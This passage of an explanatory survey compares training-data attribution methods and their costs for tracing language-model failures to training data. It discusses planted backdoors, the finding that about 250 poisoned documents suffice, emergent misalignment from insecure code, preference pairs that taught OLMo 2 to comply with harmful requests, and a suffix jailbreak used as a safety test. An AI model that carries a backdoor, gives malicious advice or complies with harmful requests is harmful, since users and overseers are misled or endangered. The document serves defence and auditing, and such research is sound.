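| Dot product of gradients | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.78 | 0.77 |

All the attribution methods got much worse when the refusals were present, and Jiao and colleagues found that the methods had flagged many refusals as unsafe. EK-FAC, which they could run only on models with about one billion parameters, saw its score fall from about 0.6 to 0.3. The classifiers' scores hardly changed, because classifiers judge what the text says and need no query, so they are the better tool for finding unsafe content. But they can't replace attribution for poison such as a review that praises James Bond or a science question with the wrong answer letter, because a safety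 classifier would find nothing unsafe in it.

In a separate check, retraining without the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made the model safer. Methods that use cosines beat those that use dot products on this task and on a test of tracing facts.

Jiao and colleagues tested fact tracing by replacing names in the training data with related wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that keyword search could no longer find the source by matching words. On the smallest model, LESS put 50% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 31% for keyword search and 38% for representation similarity. On the largest model, representation similarity and gradient cosine similarity tied at 63%.

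### Why the verdicts conflict

The pattern in the results is clearer when the tests are sorted by what else in the data resembles the poison. The figures are AUPRCs, and the first row uses RepT because the published backdoor results don't include plain similarity.

| Test | Clean data that resembles the poison | Representations | Best score from parameter gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| "TY" backdoor, three models | None with the trigger | 1.00 | 0.05–0.11 |
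| Unsafe chats | None planted | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Unsafe chats with refusals | Refusals to similar requests | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Two-mark backdoor, Qwen3 | 500 prompts with the same trigger | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Wrong answer letters, Qwen3 | Ordinary questions | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Comparing representations works when the poison looks different from the rest of the data, and it loses its advantage as the clean data come to resemble the poison. Gradient scores don't follow the same pattern, because their results also depend on the measure and the checkpoints. In the first row, the answers are free text containing an insult, and the gradient methods used the loss on the response. Nobody has tried them on that backdoor with a measure that covers only the insult, so the set-up may partly explain their poor scores.

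An investigator doesn't know in advance which row applies. In the science questions, the error is one letter, so the measure that works is easy to guess. If a model gives a subtly slanted answer to an open question, the investigator has to decide which words contain the error before computing any score. A wrong guess can lower the result, as the explanation measure lowered TracIn's from 0.87 to 0.10.

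Checking such guesses takes little compute in fine-tuning, since the defender can delete the top of each ranking and train again. Most of these studies checked only their own method this way, or checked none. Li and colleagues (2026) did so for every ranking, and retraining separated the methods more clearly than AUPRC did. Deleting the top of a ranking with an AUPRC of 0.78 ended the attack, while at 0.49 the outcome varied from run to run.

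## What does it cost to audit a large model after training, and what have audits found?

Most of the fine-tuning sets in those tests held 10,000 examples or fewer, so the researchers could score every example and often retrain the model. A developer's complete post-training data can contain millions of examples, and the pretraining corpus, the text from which a model first learns language, can contain hundreds of billions of tokens (words and pieces of words). The same scoring formulas apply at that size, but the gradients become very hard to compute and store.

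### The size of the gradients

A gradient has one number per parameter. At four bytes per number, one training example's gradient takes up 28 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, and a million examples need 28 petabytes. Lower precision helps only a little. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports that one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Random projection, which TRAK also uses, helps far more. If it shrinks each gradient to 65,536 four-byte numbers, a million examples need about 262 gigabytes, which fits on one disk.

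But the projection needs a table of random weights, which can be larger than the gradients. Shrinking 8 billion numbers to about 4,000 takes a table of 128 terabytes. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) avoid this table in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* with a method called LoGra. For one token, each entry in a layer's gradient is one of the layer's inputs times the loss gradient at one of its outputs. LoGra shrinks the list of inputs and the list of output gradients separately, then multiplies every entry in one short list by every entry in the other, so the program never builds the full gradient.

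Suppose a layer's inputs are 1 and 2 and its output gradients are 3 and 4. Multiplying each input by each output gradient gives a full table of 3, 6, 4 and 8. With random signs (+, +) the inputs shrink to 3, and with (+, −) the output gradients shrink to −1, so LoGra stores their product, −3. Adding the table's entries with the matching signs gives the same result, 3 + 6 − 4 − 8 = −3. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, shrinking each list to 64 numbers reduces 16.8 million entries to 4,096. This takes about half a million random weights, where ordinary projection would need 69 billion. Choe and colleagues estimate that the weights for the whole model take up one gigabyte.

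### Indexing once and querying often

An audit with projected gradients has two steps. First, the program computes the gradient of every training example once, shrinks it and saves it in an index. Choe and colleagues estimate that this often costs more than a million dollars for pretraining data. Then, for each query, the program computes one new gradient and compares it with the saved ones. Reading the index from disk takes most of the query time.

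Li, Le and colleagues (2026) shrink the index further in *LoRIF* by approximating each layer's small table as one column times one row, so a table of 32 by 32 numbers takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this keeps only about a third of the squared length of each gradient, but the saved space allows a much larger table, which more than makes up for the loss. They tested LoRIF on the fine-tuning data of two open models. The last column gives the tail-patch score, which is how much more probable the query's answer becomes after the model trains for one step on the examples a method ranks highest.

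| Model and data | Method | Hours to index | Size of index | Seconds for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters, 2.2 million examples | LoGra | 68 | 1,639 GiB | 782 | 0.55% |
| The same | LoRIF, small index | 68 | 81 GiB | 36 | 0.50% |
| The same | LoRIF, large index | 72 | 647 GiB | 470 | 0.99% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million examples | LoGra | 180 | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 | 0.18% |
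| The same | LoRIF, small index | 186 | 334 GiB | 223 | 0.26% |

The smaller model ran on one H200, a recent data-centre GPU, and the larger one on two. The tail-patch score is a weaker test than retraining, but repeated retraining was impractical at this size. It was possible on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Influence functions with EK-FAC had the highest LDS on that model, 0.39, but took 20 hours to answer 487 queries because they recomputed every training gradient. With their indexes already built, LoGra reached 0.31 in three and a half minutes and LoRIF reached 0.34 in just under five. Comparing representations took 0.15 seconds but had an LDS of 0.01.

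An investigator tracing one failure may not need an index, since building it requires the same gradient pass as answering the query directly. EK-FAC's preparation is also worthwhile only for someone who wants many scores, according to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. The table below compares the main families of methods.

| Method | Extra models to train | What the developer must have kept | One-off work | Work for each new query |
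|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | At least one per example | Data and training program | All the training runs | Run the query through every model |
| Datamodels | Thousands or more | Data and training program | All the training runs | Run the query through every model, then fit |
| TRAK | Usually 10 to 100 | Data and training program | One gradient pass per model | Read the index |
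| TracInCP, GAS | None | Data and several checkpoints | None | One gradient pass per checkpoint |
| Influence functions with LiSSA | None | Data and final model | None | Thousands of solver steps and one gradient pass |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | None | Data and final model | Measuring the curvature | One gradient pass, which many queries can share |
| LoGra, LoRIF | None | Data and final model | One gradient pass and the storage | Read the index |
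| Representation similarity | None | Data and final model | One pass without gradients | Compare short lists of numbers |
| MAGIC | None | A run that the developer can replay exactly | None | Three to five times the original training |

### From a filtered sample to a whole corpus

The first influence estimates for very large models relied on two shortcuts, EK-FAC and text filtering. In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Computing a gradient for every pretraining text was impractical, so the researchers computed gradients only for the texts that scored highest on TF-IDF, a standard search score that counts the words a text shares with the query and gives more weight to rare words.

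Their other shortcut was query batching, in which the program computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries before discarding it. A hundred queries then take one pass over the candidates instead of a hundred. To fit all the query gradients in memory, the researchers compressed them, reducing 16.8 million numbers to about 262,000 for a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights.

They found that the influential texts became more abstractly related to the query as models grew, and they saw signs of generalisation across languages. Surprisingly, a text's influence dropped to almost zero when it mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the query.

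LoGra, released in 2024, scored examples up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC and used a fifth of the GPU memory in a test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a data set of one billion tokens. Choe and colleagues checked the results at this scale only by looking for similarities between the top-ranked texts and the model's output. They also released LogIX, a software package that collects gradients from a developer's existing training code.

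Later that year, a method called TrackStar covered an entire pretraining corpus. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on English C4, a public collection of 365 million web passages with 160 billion tokens. They saved 65,536 numbers for every passage, about 96 terabytes at four bytes per number, and searched all of them without a filter. At LoRIF's indexing rate of 68 GPU-hours for 2.2 million examples, indexing C4 would take roughly 11,000 GPU-hours, or $28,000 at $2.50 an hour. Indexing a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would cost about $1.8 million, in line with the estimate by Choe and colleagues.

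TrackStar corrects for parameters whose gradients are always large and, like GAS, divides each gradient by its length. Chang and colleagues found the division critical at this scale. They tested the methods on facts such as the country Carleton College is in, first searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which about 2.5 on average stated each fact. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.25 if the first correct one is always fourth. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had only 300 wrong candidates but 0.001 on the full set, so a method that works on a small sample can fail on a whole corpus.

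As in the earlier TRAK experiment, text search was better at finding passages that state a fact, while the gradient method, TrackStar, was better at finding passages that affect the answer. Many of TrackStar's top passages contained only similar names or other facts of the same type. The two rankings agreed more closely for larger models.

Newer tools reduce computation or storage in other ways. One-bit projection stores a coarser version of each gradient and has been tested on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) uses only the gradients of the output layer, where the signal is concentrated. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text model to imitate influence rankings, which avoids computing a gradient for every example. This model may miss a poisoned example whose text looks ordinary, because it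 infers influence from the text.

### Finding 250 documents in a pretraining corpus

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, pretrained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every model, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

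If documents are as long as the passages in C4, about 440 tokens, the largest of these corpora holds roughly 590 million documents, and 250 poisoned documents make up one in 2.4 million. The rarest poison in the tests by Hammoudeh and Lowd was 0.07% of the data, about 1,700 times as common. If a method ranks all 250 poisoned documents above 99.99% of the clean ones, about 59,000 clean documents still rank as high as the poison, and precision is 0.4%. With the same error rate on the smallest corpus, precision would be about 15%. Precision gets worse as the corpus grows because the attacker doesn't need more poison for a larger model.

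A filter based on shared words can improve these odds. If an investigator keeps the 10,000 documents that best match the failed prompt, and a rare trigger phrase puts all 250 poisoned documents among them, precision is 2.5% before the investigator computes any gradients. Attribution also doesn't have to find every poisoned document. Once a few top-ranked documents reveal an odd phrase, an ordinary text search can find the rest.

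The same filter can also discard all the poison if the poisoned documents and the failure share no distinctive words, for example because they are in different languages. No attribution method can then recover the discarded documents. In a documented case called emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on matters unrelated to programming. A search for the words in that advice would not lead to the code.

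Gradients can sometimes link a model's harmful answers to the training data behind them. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied two models fine-tuned on insecure code. They scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code by how well their gradients aligned with those of the models' harmful answers to non-coding questions. For the Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example outscored a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. For the Qwen model, it did so 60.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Even the Mistral result would leave far too many false alarms in a corpus of 590 million documents.

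Confirming a trace by retraining is harder still, since few developers would repeat a pretraining run to check one suspicion. But if the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor barely depends on model size, as the 250-document result suggests, an investigator could run the test on small models. They could pretrain one 600-million-parameter model on 6 billion clean tokens plus the suspected documents, and a second without those documents. The two runs would take roughly 0.2% of the computing of the 13-billion-parameter run. If only the first model had the backdoor, that would show that the suspected documents can plant it, though other documents might too. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it may fail for behaviours that only large models can learn.

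### Toxic language from web text

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained models on one billion tokens of web text, then used EK-FAC to look for the passages that made them produce toxic language, with toxic completions from a public benchmark as queries. They deleted the highest-scoring passages and trained a 160-million-parameter model from scratch on the rest, but the results did not confirm that those passages caused the toxicity. Deleting up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered it by 33%, but the model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

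The researchers blamed two features of the scores. High-scoring passages were often full of common tokens such as punctuation and "the", so they subtracted the influence on non-toxic completions from the influence on toxic ones. Long documents may also contain only a few toxic words, so they scored each token separately, which is possible because a document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. They selected about 2% of the tokens this way and, in a new training run, penalized the model for assigning them a high probability.

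Toxicity in the table is the highest score among 25 completions of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Training data | 160 million parameters: toxicity / perplexity | 1 billion parameters (Llama 3.2): toxicity / perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.56 / 25.8 | 0.58 / 17.8 |
| Without passages containing banned words | 0.41 / 25.6 | 0.44 / 17.8 |
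| Without passages a toxicity classifier flags | 0.34 / 25.6 | 0.37 / 17.7 |
| With the penalty on selected tokens (IF-Guide) | 0.10 / 26.8 | 0.13 / 23.0 |

IF-Guide lowered toxicity the most, but it made the larger model noticeably less fluent. Its penalty teaches a model to avoid certain tokens, which would probably reduce toxic output even if those tokens had not caused it. The result supports using IF-Guide to train less toxic models, but it is weaker evidence that the influence scores identified the cause of the toxicity.

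Scoring the billion tokens took 145 hours on one GPU with the Llama model, and 7.5 hours with the 160-million-parameter model and some speed-ups. The tokens chosen with the small model worked nearly as well for training the larger models.

### A fault in a released model's preference data

The most realistic audit, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), examined a fault that nobody had planted in OLMo 2, an open model family from the research institute Ai2. After fine-tuning the model, its developers trained it on 378,341 preference pairs, each with a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one. The answers came from 20 language models, and GPT-4o's grades determined which were accepted.

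Without starting from a known failure, Xiao and Aranguri compared a model's answers to a random sample of real user prompts before and after preference training. They grouped the changes in its answers with the training pairs that pushed in the same direction. One group contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the model refused before preference training and answered afterward. In further tests, the 7-billion-parameter model almost always refused harmful requests, but it complied about 7.6% of the time when they included a harmless condition such as "no more than 50 words". Safety tests that pose harmful requests on their own would miss this.

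To rank the training pairs, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the model's internal representation of the rejected answer from that of the accepted one. They also subtracted the representations of refusals from those of harmful answers on 150 prompts that triggered the fault, and averaged the differences. They then ranked each pair by the cosine similarity between its difference and this average. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. They removed the top pairs and repeated the preference training. The table gives the rate of harmful answers afterwards.

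| Ranking | Cost of ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Differences between representations | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| LESS (gradients) | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| A language model that judges toxicity | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

Removal and retraining confirmed the trace, at least in part. Removing 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the harmful rate by more than half, while the model's scores on mathematics and instruction-following held steady. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs lowered the rate to 1.7% but also somewhat reduced the mathematics score. After random removals, the rate ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%, so small differences in the table may be noise. Xiao and Aranguri's error margins cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

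They also found that some of the 20 models had written far more than their share of the accepted answers in the top 3,000 pairs. Removing all the pairs from the four most over-represented models lowered the harmful rate to 2.3%, or to 1.2% with a variant of the ranking. For a defender, this is like finding which outside source supplied the poisoned data.

### Misaligned behaviour from bad advice and ordinary instructions

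Other audits start from data that researchers chose because it makes a model misbehave. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 45% of unrelated test questions. The team scored the examples with EleutherAI's open tool Bergson, using both EK-FAC and the cosine between gradients, and retrained the model 12 times for each set of examples they deleted.

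Deleting the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while deleting a random fifth hardly changed it. Deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore ranked the examples meaningfully, but deletion did not remove the behaviour. The examples were probably redundant, since training on a random 5% of them produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. WildGuard, the safety classifier, was less useful here because every example was harmful and it had to pick out the worst.

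Scores computed on one model also worked on others, but less well than scores from the model being audited. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks examples from similar data by their effect on traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and also tests the ranking by retraining.

Reddy and colleagues applied their method to the ordinary instruction data in Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset. They used LoRIF's compressed gradients without the curvature correction, and computed gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. Indexing all 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients aligned best with those of unsafe answers and trained Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on the rest.

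Reddy and colleagues, most of whom work at DatologyAI, measured safety with an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. Removing examples and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by up to 22% compared with training on the full set, more than filtering with a language-model judge did. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic story problems, which no content filter would flag as unsafe. Most of the vulnerability remained after 188,000 examples were removed, so the experiment did not identify a small set of examples responsible for it.

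### Who can run an audit

Few outsiders have the data an audit needs, and fewer can retrain the model to confirm the result. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they considered it the only recent, competitive open model whose developers release the post-training data, software and intermediate checkpoints. This limited them to one model family. They tested only one harmful behaviour because each check required a full round of preference training. The Apertus developers also publish their fine-tuning data, which made it possible to test LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model.

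Most developers of open-weight models release the parameters but not the training data, so outsiders can study how the models behave but can't trace a failure to a training document. For closed models, only the developer or an outside auditor it gives access to can run the audit. Even the developer may no longer have the original data if a supplier has since changed or withdrawn it.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model has only part of the model's training data. It can audit its own examples with little compute, but if the backdoor came from pretraining, the poisoned examples are not among them. An attribution method will still rank the company's examples, but deleting the top-ranked ones and fine-tuning again would not remove the failure. That is a sign that the cause lies in data the company has never seen.
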